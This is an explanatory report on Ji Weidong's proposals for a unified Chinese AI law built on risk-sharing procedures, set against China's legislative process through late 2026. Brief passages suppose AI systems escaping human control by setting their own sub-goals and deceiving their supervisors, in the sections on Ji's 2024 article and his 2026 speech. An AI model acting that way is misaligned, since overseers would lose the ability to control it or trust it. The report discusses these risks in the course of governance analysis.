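# Ji Weidong on Chinese AI legislation and regulatory design

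## Who is Ji Weidong, and what laws is he arguing about?

Ji Weidong (季卫东) is a legal scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in China. He specializes in the sociology of law, which studies how legal rules and institutions work in practice, and in recent years he has also written about artificial intelligence. In a 2025 paper, he and Zhao Zerui argued that China should have a unified AI law, a single national statute covering AI in general. They wanted the law to center on procedures for sharing information about risk rather than on detailed government planning. China currently governs AI through older statutes on data and networks and through separate rules for particular technologies. Its government has been preparing a general AI law since 2023 but had not passed one by early November 2026, so the law's contents are still undecided.

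### Career and posts

Ji received his first law degree from Peking University in 1983, then earned a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University. According to his faculty page, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Ji Weidong*, he was a visiting scholar at Stanford Law School in 1991–1992 and taught as a professor at Kobe University from 1996 to 2008. He then served as dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong's law school until 2018 and is now a University Professor there.

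Legal procedure is the oldest subject in Ji's work that bears on AI, and the AI law that he and Zhao propose is largely a law of procedure. He published *The Significance of Legal Procedures* in 2004 and returned to the subject in 2025 with *Procedure and Argumentation*. His books on technology start in 2020, with an edited volume on legal change in the AI era. He followed it with a book on the metaverse in 2023 and two more edited volumes in 2024, one of them on computational law and data ethics.

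Ji is president of the China Institute for Socio-Legal Studies and director of the Center for AI Governance and Law, both at Shanghai Jiao Tong. He also chairs the Association for Computational Law within the China Computer Federation, and he founded and edits the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*. He is a consultant to the expert committee of Shanghai's national pilot zone for AI and co-chairs the board of the United Nations University (UNU) Global AI Network, which UNU launched in Macau in 2024.

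Ji probably still holds all of these posts. The faculty page is undated, but the newest book on it is from 2025. UNU's blog post *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (26 May 2026), which reports his keynote at Tech Week Shanghai, confirms the UNU co-chairmanship and a distinguished chair at Shanghai Jiao Tong. The university lists some of his better-known public roles as past appointments, including his vice-chairmanship of the Ministry of Education's committee on legal education, his presidency of the Shanghai Rule of Law Association and his seat on a World Economic Forum council on justice.

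Neither institution mentions Ji having any part in drafting the official AI law. His advisory work for the Shanghai pilot zone is local, and nothing links it to the national bill. He is best seen as an outside scholar with good institutional standing, whose proposals the drafters may or may not have looked at.

### How China makes rules about AI

Statutes rank highest in the ordinary legal order, and only the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, or its Standing Committee can pass them. The full congress holds one session a year, while the Standing Committee meets throughout the year and so does most of the legislating. On 6 November 2026, for example, the Standing Committee adopted several laws at the close of its session, and President Xi Jinping signed the orders promulgating them, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

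The State Council (China's cabinet) issues administrative regulations, which rank below statutes. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which cover their own subjects and rank lower still. Most of China's AI-specific regulation consists of departmental rules, including the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, and the rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for technology that generates or alters media. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, discussed these rules in a July 2026 Legal Daily interview, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. He said the duties to register algorithms, disclose how they work and assess their security should move to a higher legal rank in due course, because that would give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

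A government bill goes through several stages before it becomes a statute, according to the circular that issued the State Council's 2025 legislative plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025). A ministry drafts the text and consults other departments whose powers it affects. The Ministry of Justice then reviews the draft, and may send it back for further study or, for urgent, high-priority projects, organise the drafting itself. The State Council then submits the bill to the Standing Committee.

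Both bodies publish an annual legislative work plan, and much of the reporting on China's AI law consists of close readings of these plans. A plan is a schedule with no legal force. NPC Observer (2024), a website that follows the Chinese legislature, described the Standing Committee's version as a statement of priorities that includes both projects for review and projects for research, a crucial distinction here. The Standing Committee sorts its projects into bills already under review, bills due for a first review, and "preparatory" projects. For preparatory projects, it only asks the responsible bodies to carry out research and drafting, and says it will schedule a review if circumstances allow. There is also a five-year plan, which needs the approval of the Communist Party's central leadership. It ranks projects in three categories by priority or readiness (NPC Observer, 2023).

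Academics also write draft laws, called scholars' drafts. These have no official status, but in translation they can easily be mistaken for government bills because they take the form of a statute. The best-known early example is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Academics were still producing new drafts in October 2026, when a group at Zhejiang University proposed one.

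### One law or many

Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a unified AI law. The alternative is to continue with sectoral rules, which each cover a particular technology or use. In his *Legal Daily* interview, Zhi argued for putting sectoral rules first. He said that uses of AI differ so much between industries that a law covering them all risks becoming little more than vague principles, whereas a narrow rule can deal with a known problem. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments build up the experience that a general law would need. Zhi expects a unified law eventually, but he wants lawmakers to understand first how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules are performing. These conditions are sensible, but because the technology changes every few months, they could also justify waiting indefinitely.

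In the same interview, Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, was more specific about what a general law should do. He wants it to provide a framework that directs the industry towards the social values at stake and establishes who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. That is closer to Ji's interest in procedure, although Dai did not mention Ji.

China's civil and criminal codes already apply to AI, as do the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Three regulatory ideas come up repeatedly in discussions of what a unified AI law would add to them.

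Risk-based regulation imposes stricter duties on AI systems or uses with higher estimated risk. A film recommender might have to provide little more than an explanation to users, while a system that diagnoses cancer might need testing and approval before sale. The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent law of this type.

Agile governance means making rules quickly and revising them as technology and evidence change. Chinese officials use a related phrase, "small, fast and nimble" (小快灵) legislation, for short texts aimed at a single problem. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) reports that Wu Zeng, the vice minister of justice, praised this method at a press conference in May 2026. One of his examples was a narrow regulation on supplying international cruise ships in port.

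Soft law consists of guidelines, standards and voluntary commitments that influence conduct but are not legally binding. The UNU post on Ji's keynote uses the term to describe the American approach, in contrast to the "hard law" of the European Union. It places China between the two, with binding statutes on data and security supplemented by more flexible tools such as algorithm registration. It is unclear from the post whether this comparison is Ji's or the UNU writer's.

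### The official AI law, 2023 to November 2026

The AI law first appeared in the 2023 legislative work plan of the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 6 June 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became famous. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a forum run by DigiChina at Stanford University, noted how quietly the law was announced. The plan's annex, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), named 17 bills that the State Council intended to submit to the Standing Committee. It placed the AI law in a separate, longer list of bills to prepare, between a law on broadcasting and a law on pharmacists.

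Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the draft law kept that preparatory status in the State Council's plan of May 2024. The Standing Committee's plan for the same year, *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024), listed legislative projects on "the healthy development of AI" in its preparatory group, but no "AI law" by name.

That July, Wang Hongyu, who directed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, explained the slow pace at a conference in Beijing. He said that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity and that lawmakers should not exaggerate AI's early risks. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, he said courts and legislators should first interpret existing law flexibly, for instance on the use of copyrighted works to train models. Local governments or the State Council could then make rules for specific uses,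 as they had for connected vehicles. For pressing problems, the legislature could pass a narrow law or amend an old one. A general AI law should cover only basic questions common to the whole field. The newsletter's author concluded that no AI law would pass for at least two to three years, and more than two years later, none has.

The State Council's 2025 plan no longer lists a "draft AI law", either among the 16 bills for submission or among the 25 in preparation. But a sentence at the end of its passage on science, education and culture still calls for advancing legislative work on the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee, in *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025), left AI in the preparatory group in almost the same words as the year before. The State Council did not explain why it stopped naming the bill. The change fits the gradual approach that Wang had described, since it commits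 the government to legislating on AI without committing it to a particular statute.

Amending existing law was faster. In October 2025, a spokesman for the Legislative Affairs Commission described a revision of the Cybersecurity Law as a response to new problems AI creates online (China Daily, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*, 2025). By July 2026, Zhi counted the revised law's new AI clauses among the achievements of Chinese AI legislation.

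In 2026 official language on AI legislation became more ambitious. Justice Minister He Rong promised in March to accelerate research on it, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The State Council and the Standing Committee both released their annual plans on 11 May. The State Council now undertook to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on the healthy development of AI and laws covering data, computing power and algorithms, along with rules for important uses. The Standing Committee was more reserved. Its plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, and AI is in neither group. AI remains a preparatory project for the third year in a row, alongside online violence and support for agriculture.

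The two plans differ mostly because the State Council and the Standing Committee have different roles. The State Council can press its ministries to work faster, but it cannot put a law to a vote. The Standing Committee's plan allows it to take up unlisted bills when the Party leadership's decisions require it, so a bill with preparatory status has no set date but could still advance suddenly.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, has since become visibly involved. According to the headline of a 31 July news report, IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026), the agency would speed up work on the "AI Law". But in the body of the report, the NDRC spokesman discusses risk monitoring and the effects of AI on jobs and doesn't mention a statute, so the headline is weak evidence that the old name is back in use.

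Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made a firmer statement on 3 November. She said that China would review its experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). She wanted this legislation to form the main structure of a wider body of AI law. At the same time, the government would work on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, and on safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This is the clearest official support so far for a general law with sectoral rules around it, but Wang gave no timetable and did not promise a single statute of the kind that Ji and Zhao want.

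Caixin noted in the same report that China still had no unified national AI law. Three days later the Standing Committee ended its session by adopting laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, along with a revised Water Law. The only AI measure Xinhua reported from the session was the ratification of the agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

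## What kind of AI law does Ji want?

Ji wants a law that sets out how to make decisions about AI risks but leaves most of those decisions to the people involved. The main source for this idea is *How Can Law Realize Dynamic Governance*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Zhao, an assistant researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In the abstract, Ji and Zhao criticize foreign AI laws and then propose a design for China's. They say little there about procedure, such as who would take part in a decision or what would happen if the participants disagreed.

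### From uncertainty to "dynamic governance"

Ji and Zhao begin by arguing that the uncertainty of AI drove the worldwide wave of AI legislation and made the resulting laws differ widely.

They describe three models. In the European Union, government regulators supervise AI according to its risks. The United States lets the market lead and industries govern themselves. In Japan, government and business cooperate, and soft law guides companies.

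According to Ji and Zhao, all three models treat law as the government's tool for carrying out a static idea of governance, in which one party chooses a way to control AI and keeps to it even as the technology changes. They say this encourages a conceit (自负), the belief that the government or the market can cope with AI's uncertainty alone.

Other Chinese scholars share part of this diagnosis. Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式AI治理*, argues that regulators understand complex settings far less than the organizations and people working in them. She adds that companies have much stronger incentives to develop technology than officials have to govern it.

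The charge fits Japan least well. If government and business already work together there, neither is acting alone, so the complaint must be that other people affected by AI have no part in it. The three labels are also open to dispute. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, classify the EU's model as paternalist, the United States' as "night-watchman", and both China's and Britain's as "partner". By their account, China already has some of the cooperation that Ji and Zhao want a new law to create.

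Ji and Zhao's remedy is "dynamic governance", in which several parties keep making decisions about risk by communicating with each other. The unified AI law would set procedures for this communication and use them to make the government remove "risk asymmetry" from the market. Ji and Zhao do not define that term in the abstract, but it probably means that one side, usually the developer, knows much more about a danger than the people exposed to it. Under "risk symmetry", everyone involved would have comparable information. The stakeholders in each setting could then discuss the risk, decide quickly, answer for their decision and share the risk.

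The government therefore keeps a large role, but the law would also be directed at the government. Ji and Zhao use the verb 督促, "to supervise and urge", with the government as its object. The verb is fairly mild, and it leaves open whether a citizen could sue a ministry for failing to close an information gap.

A law of this kind could also answer Zhi's objection that a unified statute would be too vague. A hospital and a bank need different safety standards, but they could follow the same procedure for disclosing risks and reaching a decision. But Ji does not seem to think one statute would be enough. In a June 2026 opinion piece for Caixin, *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭*, he called for timely legislation specifically on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

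### An example: a hospital buys a diagnostic model

In a hypothetical case that does not come from Ji and Zhao, a hospital wants to buy a model for detecting lung cancer in chest scans. In the developer's own tests, the model missed 5 of every 100 cancers on new scanners and 15 of every 100 on older ones. The hospital has older scanners, but the developer has told it only that the model is "highly accurate".

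The table shows what might happen under a simplified version of each model.

| Model | Who learns the error rates? | Who decides? | Who answers for a missed cancer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government risk regulation (EU) | The regulator, and the hospital as far as the rules require | The regulator decides whether the model may go on sale, then the hospital decides whether to buy it | The developer if it broke the rules, the hospital if it misused the model |
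| Industry self-government (US) | Whoever the developer chooses to tell, or a buyer with enough bargaining power | The developer and the hospital, by contract | Whoever the contract or a court holds liable |
| Soft-law guidance (Japan) | The hospital, if the developer follows guidelines on disclosure | The developer and the hospital, with official guidance | The developer mainly through its reputation, unless ordinary liability law applies |
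| Dynamic governance (Ji and Zhao) | The developer, the hospital, its doctors and patients' representatives | These parties together | The parties that made the decision, which also share the risk |

Real regulatory systems are more mixed than this. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, requires makers of high-risk AI to give users information about its accuracy, including its performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. The United States reviews many medical devices before sale. The gap between these systems and Ji and Zhao's is therefore smaller for a hospital than for an employer buying software to sort job applications, because American buyers of that software have fewer such protections.

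Under Ji and Zhao's approach, the government would ensure that the developer disclosed its results for each type of scanner. The hospital's managers, its doctors, patients' representatives and the developer would then all look at the same figures. They might allow the model to give only a second opinion, with a radiologist still reading every scan, and agree to review the results after six months. They would also record their reasons and settle in advance how the developer and the hospital would split any compensation. The disclosure, the joint decision, the accountability and the sharing of risk are in Ji and Zhao's abstract. The second opinion, the six-month review and the compensation agreement are guesses about what those principles would mean in practice.

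Sharing the risk is hard because the developer and the hospital can divide only the financial cost of a mistake, while the patient has the cancer. A hospital could also argue that patients had accepted the risk because their representatives took part in the decision. Legislators would have to specify whether taking part affects anyone's right to compensation.

### How this differs from risk tiers and fast rule-making

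The EU's AI Act has four levels of risk: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. *人工智能风险的法律规制* (2024), a Chinese article on the Act, calls this grading unscientific and rigid and recommends regulating AI according to the setting in which people use it. In the hospital example, a tiered system would grade the model as a diagnostic tool, whichever scanner the hospital owned. Ji and Zhao's procedure would let a hospital with old scanners reach a different decision from one with new scanners, and revise that decision after buying better equipment.

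Settings can also become fixed categories. The legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia wants China's future AI legislation to turn static grading by setting into a dynamic regulatory process, according to the editors of the journal *Twenty-First Century* (2026). He worries that strict regulation will stifle innovation, whereas Ji and Zhao's abstract is mainly about who knows about a risk and who decides.

Doing without risk tiers altogether would be difficult. Holding a stakeholder meeting for every purchase, even of a spell-checker, would be impractical, so the law would need some threshold for starting the procedure, and that threshold would be a simple risk tier. Ji and Zhao could accept this and still object to using the tier to settle everything that follows.

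Ji and Zhao also use the word "agile" in an unusual way. Agile governance normally refers to how the authorities make rules. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), for example, recommends "moving fast in small steps". Ji and Zhao apply the word to the decisions of stakeholders, which could change while the statute stayed the same. If the developer in the example released a version that missed only 7 cancers in 100 on older scanners, the hospital and the other parties could reconsider their decision without waiting for a ministry to amend any rules.

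### Ji's earlier work on procedure

In *The Change of Judicial Power in China*, Ji (2021) quotes his 1993 essay on legal procedure, in which he complained that China's old criminal laws fixed punishments so precisely that judges had almost no discretion. He wrote that China's ancestors might have designed software for automatic sentencing if computers had existed. Such laws limited arbitrary judgments but also suppressed choice, which Ji regarded as the value of legal process.

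The joke came true in 2006, when courts in Shandong province began using software to help set sentences. In the 2021 article, Ji accepts that such software could reduce abuses of discretion, but he warns that standardized sentencing ignores local knowledge and the circumstances of a case. He has a similar worry about legal reasoning by computer, and in *人工智能时代的法律议论*, an article on legal argument in the age of AI, he asks for expert supervision and for judicial systems that leave room for interpretation and debate. He doubts detailed planning in AI law for similar reasons.

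The 1993 essay also explains why people accept the results of a procedure. Qin Tiezheng (2003), in *法學家的現實挑戰*, writes that Ji's procedures exclude differences in social status and give everyone a formally equal chance to take part. Nobody can predict the outcome at the start, so each side has a reason to join in. Ji compared the effect to a silkworm binding itself in its own cocoon. Risk symmetry looks like an extension of this idea, because equal standing in a discussion is of little use to a patient who has never seen the error rates.

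The closest link to the 2025 proposal is Ji's short 2010 essay on risk and the rule of law, *風險性與法治*, which already contained most of the proposal's ideas but did not apply them to AI. Ji observed that modern risks set the people who make decisions against the people who live with the consequences. He argued that law therefore had to address how society distributes dangers as well as wealth, and to spread decision-making power more widely. He proposed public hearings before and after decisions, protection for minority opinions, and rules that officials could improve by trial and error. He also wanted less advance approval by officials and more monitoring of results and review by courts.

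A decade later, Ji's *為了二十一世紀的制度範式創新* (2020) added a reason for putting communication at the center. He drew on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought the basic elements of society were acts of communication rather than the actions of individuals. In this view, communication brings complexity but also helps reduce it. That would explain why Ji and Zhao expect communication to control uncertainty, but the theory is about society in general and is not evidence that a particular hospital committee would make good decisions.

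### Can the procedure work?

Much depends on who chooses the participants. Ji and Zhao refer only to "diverse stakeholders" in the abstract. A hospital that picked its own patients' representatives could easily pick agreeable ones. Ji's 2010 essay contains a partial answer. He suggested turning some matters that officials decide into rights that the people concerned can exercise directly. Applied to AI, this could mean letting a patients' group claim a seat without an invitation.

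China has some relevant experience. Since 2005, local governments have assessed whether major decisions might threaten social stability. In *社会稳定风险评估的法治批判与转型*, Lin Hongchao argues that these assessments originally undermined the rule of law and could encourage officials to do nothing. Governments later added public participation and communication about risk to make the assessments more useful and credible. Lin believes they can make decisions more democratic if they have a sensible scope and use participatory methods, and if officials do not treat the results as rigidly binding. He also wants them to start when officials first propose or plan a project. For the hospital, that would mean consulting patients before it signed the contract.

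Participation can also backfire. Feng Jianpeng's *主观程序正义研究及其启示* describes a "frustration effect" in which a procedure that looks fair can leave people more dissatisfied if they distrust the institution as a whole. Feng connects this with "participation fatigue" in Chinese public decision-making. Ji and Zhao's procedure would have to give participants some real influence over the result, or the hospital could lose more trust than it gained.

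The developer may not know the error rates either. Risk symmetry would then be perfect in a narrow sense, because everyone would be equally ignorant. Ji and Zhao do not deal with this case in the abstract, but Ji's 2010 essay stresses collecting information, testing evidence and learning from experience. It also suggests insurance and no-fault liability, under which a victim can receive compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The hospital could run the model alongside its radiologists for a few months before relying on it, with insurance for harms that nobody foresaw. This seems a sound answer for errors that show up quickly, but it works less well for harms that take years to appear.

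People with good information may still disagree about risk. Qi Jiangang, in *风险认知模式及其行政法制之意蕴*, cites a study by the American psychologist Paul Slovic of how people rank the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The public ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 24th, while experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th. Qi says the two groups disagree about what risk is, what makes it serious and how to measure it. He recommends common standards for risk information, with regular updates. These would help the hospital's doctors and patients discuss the same figures, but the procedure would still need a rule for settling disagreements, such as a vote or a veto. In 2010, Ji advised comparing the risks of each option and choosing the lesser harm, but this leaves open whose comparison should count.

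Ji and Zhao want all this to happen quickly. Zhang Kangzhi (2022), in *风险社会对参与决策的拷问*, doubts that it can. He argues that standardized participatory procedures are bound to be too slow for the sudden events that risky, complex societies face. Ji recognized the problem in 2010, when he wrote that emergencies need decisive action. He wanted lawmakers to prepare emergency arrangements and to provide for review and correction afterwards. For example, the hospital could agree beforehand that any doctor may switch the model off if it misses several cancers in a week. Agents are harder, because one agent may take hundreds of actions in an hour and no group of people could discuss each of them. Stakeholders could only set limits in advance and check the records later.

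The proposal is weakest for risks that fall on everyone. A hospital has identifiable doctors and patients, but a model that helps criminals attack banks or power grids could harm people who have never heard of it. No meeting could represent them all, and the developer's customers might accept a risk that falls mostly on others. Ji is aware of such dangers, and notes in a footnote to his essay *加速主義* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model showed a striking ability to find software flaws, which threatened banks and hospitals and led American authorities to begin intervening.

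Jiang favors decentralized governance for most purposes but considers centralized public power indispensable for AI conduct that causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values. Ji and Zhao could adopt this exception and still keep their procedure for hospitals and other specific settings. They would then need to say where the exception begins, and someone in government would have to decide that before the stakeholders met.

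## How does Ji weigh innovation against safety?

Ji thinks AI is developing faster than legal and political institutions can adapt. He wants to close the gap by rethinking those institutions, but he does not specify how much innovation a country should give up to be safer. He sets out these views mainly in an essay on American accelerationism and a speech in Shanghai, both published or reported in 2026, and in an earlier article that deals partly with large language models.

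### The accelerationism essay

In *加速主義*, Ji asks whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0" for the digital age. The original Washington Consensus was a set of free-market policies, such as privatization and deregulation, that Washington-based institutions urged on developing countries from the late 1980s. The essay grew out of a forum at the University of Hong Kong on 9 October 2025. The law faculty's program, *人工智能監管法哲學論壇 Symposium on the Jurisprudence of AI Regulation* (2025), lists Ji's talk under a different title, "21st-century new realism and AI regulation". He must have revised the text afterwards, because it mentions events as late as April 2026.

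Ji begins by distinguishing humanists, who believe that consciousness and unspoken know-how set people apart from computers, from transhumanists, who expect machines to do everything that people do and perhaps to replace them. He then divides transhumanists by their approach to law into "normativists", who want strict regulation of AI research and development, and accelerationists, who want to promote innovation. This division is odd, since a humanist could also want strict regulation, for instance to protect privacy. Ji says little about normativism because others have written so much about it. Accelerationists interest him because they recognize the dangers of AI but have very unusual ideas about how to respond.

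He traces these ideas to the British philosopher Nick Land, who argued in the 1990s that technology and capitalism accelerate each other and will eventually dissolve the modern state. Left-wing accelerationists later broke with Land because they thought capitalism held technology back, and they wanted to use technology for social change. Land himself moved towards the American blogger Curtis Yarvin and systematized Yarvin's idea of "neo-cameralism". A neo-cameralist state would be run like a company, by a ruler resembling a chief executive. It would make decisions using market signals, technical systems and even AI algorithms instead of public opinion. People who disliked the result could leave, and Land considered this right of exit the only universal human right.

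Ji believes the second Trump administration has put some of this into practice. He cites the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk proposed, and the dismissal of more than 1,300 State Department employees through what he regards as an undemocratic procedure. He also notes that Vice President JD Vance has publicly praised the ideas of Yarvin and the investor Peter Thiel.

Ji points to "effective accelerationism", a movement that arose after ChatGPT's release in 2022 and favors developing general AI as fast as possible. He says three American policy documents reflect its ideas "more or less": a House bill of May 2025 that would have banned state and local regulation of AI for ten years, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and legislative framework of March 2026.

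The link is plausible but loose, because politicians might support the same policies simply to lower companies' costs or to compete with China. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban from the bill, so there was no consensus even in Washington. Ji also doesn't show other countries adopting these policies, as many did with those of the original Washington Consensus. He ends by asking, without answering, whether "broligarchy", the merging of male technology leaders with state power, might define a new consensus.

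China appears in the essay almost entirely as a place that accelerationists admire. Land moved to Shanghai after leaving Warwick University in 1998. Ji suggests that Land saw the city's skyscrapers, smart-city projects and World AI Conference as a way out of Western modernity. Yarvin and Land also praised Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai for their authoritarian development. Ji does not discuss whether they understood these places correctly, and he makes no proposal for Chinese law. His only recommendation is that people studying AI should look beyond technology and industry to changing social norms and new models of the state and law.

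The editors of *Twenty-First Century* summarize the essay as a warning about the uncertainty created by accelerationism. That summary is fair, though Ji spends far more time on the history of accelerationism than on its risks. Sun Xiaoxia, who spoke at the same forum, was much more direct about China. In *中國人工智能立法* (2026), he argues that "risk anxiety" should not dominate the country's AI law and that China should neither copy the EU's focus on risk nor simply follow America's preference for innovation.

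Ji says effective accelerationists imagine society as a "heterarchy", a network of self-organizing groups that coordinate through feedback, with no authority above them. This resembles Ji and Zhao's dynamic governance, although Ji does not draw the comparison. But Ji and Zhao would keep the government involved and make participants answer for their decisions, which would help a patient harmed by a faulty diagnosis more than the freedom to go elsewhere would.

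### Large models and the Chinese state

Ji had already written about China's support for AI. In *The Transmutation of Sovereignty* (2024), he lists four risks of large language models. They collect so much personal information that their operators could steer users against the users' interests. They produce falsehoods that sound confident, and raise difficult copyright questions. They may also expose secrets or help people manipulate public opinion. His larger worry is that models that set their own sub-goals could escape human control and develop values very different from ours.

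Meanwhile, the government was helping companies build more AI models. In April 2023 the science ministry launched a consortium to connect supercomputing centers across the country. That July a national standards body set up a group to write tests for large models, led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and companies including Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba. Ji accepts that shared infrastructure and a common base model could prevent wasteful duplication, but he warns that they would also strengthen the "Algorithmic Leviathan", his name for a state that exercises power through algorithms.

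Ji's remedy is to combine legal due process with "technical due process", meaning rules about who writes code, who controls the programmers, and how to justify code beforehand or correct it later. He also wants different AI systems to check each other, but he does not explain how. These checks would offer little protection if all the systems came from the same base model and shared its faults.

### The 2026 speech

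Ji turned to practical measures in his keynote at Tech Week Shanghai. UNU's account of the speech mixes his points with background. The unnamed writer reports that Ji said AI is outpacing institutions, criticized the idea that "AI ethics" is a sufficient basis for governance, divided tasks between three kinds of organization, emphasized international standards, and compared AI governance to a marathon. The writer does not attribute other passages to Ji, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that about 1% of AI research funding goes to safety and Stanford University's figure of $581.7 billion for corporate investment in AI in 2025.

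The UNU writer defines accelerationism as the idea that technology grows faster than legal and political systems, whereas in the essay it is a political program with supporters. The post's references include Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown", so Ji may well have discussed accelerationism in the speech, but the definition could be the writer's rather than Ji's.

The central idea is goal alignment. Moral values differ between civilizations, so a single global ethics for AI would be politically divisive and hard to defend intellectually. Governments should instead make sure that AI systems are predictable, auditable, controllable and "structurally safe" in every country. UNU introduces the term "goal alignment" right after an argument credited to Ji, so the idea is probably his. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the aims people intend, but UNU's account is more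 about whether people can inspect and control the system.

Ji divides the work between governments, companies and international organizations. Suppose the developer of the lung-cancer model described earlier wants to improve it at a laboratory abroad and then sell it in several countries. The case and its numbers are illustrative.

Governments would set the legal baseline, such as a duty to test the model and disclose its errors. A safety threshold for data transfers might let the developer send 10,000 scans abroad freely but require a security review for a million. A "negative list" would name the restricted kinds of data, and all other data could be transferred. Under an algorithmic accountability system, a particular company or person would have to explain the model's results and answer for them. Governments and companies would also set up regulatory sandboxes together. In one, three hospitals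 might try a new version under supervision before the regulator decided whether to allow general sale.

The developer would have to build safety into the product, for example by recording each diagnosis so that auditors could later compare it with the patient's condition. Ji recommends following standards from the International Organization for Standardization and guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. International organizations would then bring national standards closer together and help arrange cross-border certification, so the developer might not have to repeat the same test in every country.

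These are sensible measures for a diagnostic model, but many of them concern data and trade. UNU presents the speech as a response to superintelligence, and a limit on exporting scans would do little to restrain a system that can deceive its supervisors. Auditing and real-time oversight are more relevant, but only if the auditors can understand what such a system is doing. Ji and Zhao had wanted the stakeholders in each setting to decide about risk, but the three-part framework gives patients no role of their own. Perhaps Ji assumes that governments would consult them, or perhaps he left them out because his subject was international cooperation.

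### From Japan to China

Ji and Zhao compared the EU, the United States and Japan. UNU replaces Japan with China and applies the label "soft law", which Ji and Zhao had used for Japan, to the United States. Its only remaining reference to Japan is a mention of "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese initiative from 2019, in the passage on American policy.

UNU's criticism is milder than Ji and Zhao's. They faulted all three of their models for static governance, while UNU concludes that each model has strengths but none is sufficient alone. European rules protect data but burden small companies, and American flexibility encourages innovation but gives large companies great influence over policy. Ji and Zhao wanted a new kind of law for China, whereas UNU presents China as an existing model of "structured flexibility". Since the writer does not credit this comparison to Ji, it is weak evidence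 that he has become more satisfied with Chinese regulation.

The comparison is also more about data governance than AI governance. For the EU, the writer names the data protection regulation and two laws on digital services and markets, but not the AI Act. The account of China is based on the three main statutes on data and security, data exchanges, algorithm filing and the "Data 20" policy on data markets, and does not mention the Interim Measures.

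### Patience and agility

Ji bases his call for patience on history. According to UNU, he said that the legal and corporate systems of the industrial age took decades to settle, and that AI will probably need a similar period of experiment and negotiation. A year earlier, he and Zhao had asked for "agile" decisions about risk.

The two demands are compatible because "agile" in that paper describes stakeholders' decisions, not the statute. A hospital could change how it uses a model within a week even if legislators took years to work out who should take part in such decisions and who should pay when they go wrong.

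But waiting to regulate is risky when a mistake can't be undone. Industrial societies could pass safety laws after factory accidents, though too late for the workers already injured. Ji's 2024 article mentions that large models could cause "irreversible disasters" and lists a pause in their development among the responses experts had proposed. If he takes that possibility seriously, some limits have to come before the decades of experiment. The legal baselines in his speech could provide those limits, but UNU does not report which baselines he considers urgent.

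Officials could also use his argument to postpone a general AI law, because almost any delay can be described as historical patience. Ji probably does not intend this, since he called for timely legislation on AI agents in June 2026.

### Can "controllable" and "safe" be neutral?

Goal alignment is attractive because countries that disagree about religion or democracy might still agree on how to test a machine. Engineers can measure predictability without settling any moral question, and auditors can check whether a company kept complete records, but safety is harder to assess.

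If the lung-cancer model were used to screen 10,000 people, 100 of whom had cancer, a sensitive setting might miss 5 cancers and wrongly flag 900 healthy people, while a cautious setting might miss 15 and wrongly flag 200. Both settings could be equally predictable, auditable and controllable. The sensitive setting finds ten more cancers but also produces 700 more false alarms, some of which will lead to unnecessary biopsies, and no technical standard can determine whether that is worth it.

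What counts as "controllable" also depends on who has control. A government might call a chatbot controllable because officials can make it avoid certain subjects, and its users might object for the same reason. Ji's concept of the Algorithmic Leviathan shows that he understands this problem, since a model under perfect state control could be what he fears.

Sun defines safety more fully: an AI system is safe when its abilities suit a specific task and people can explain, supervise and correct what it does and hold someone responsible. He puts human judgment before efficiency in courts and schools, but lets efficiency come first in media and industry as long as companies respect copyright, truthfulness and labor protections. His approach requires more political agreement than Ji's, but it makes the value choices explicit.

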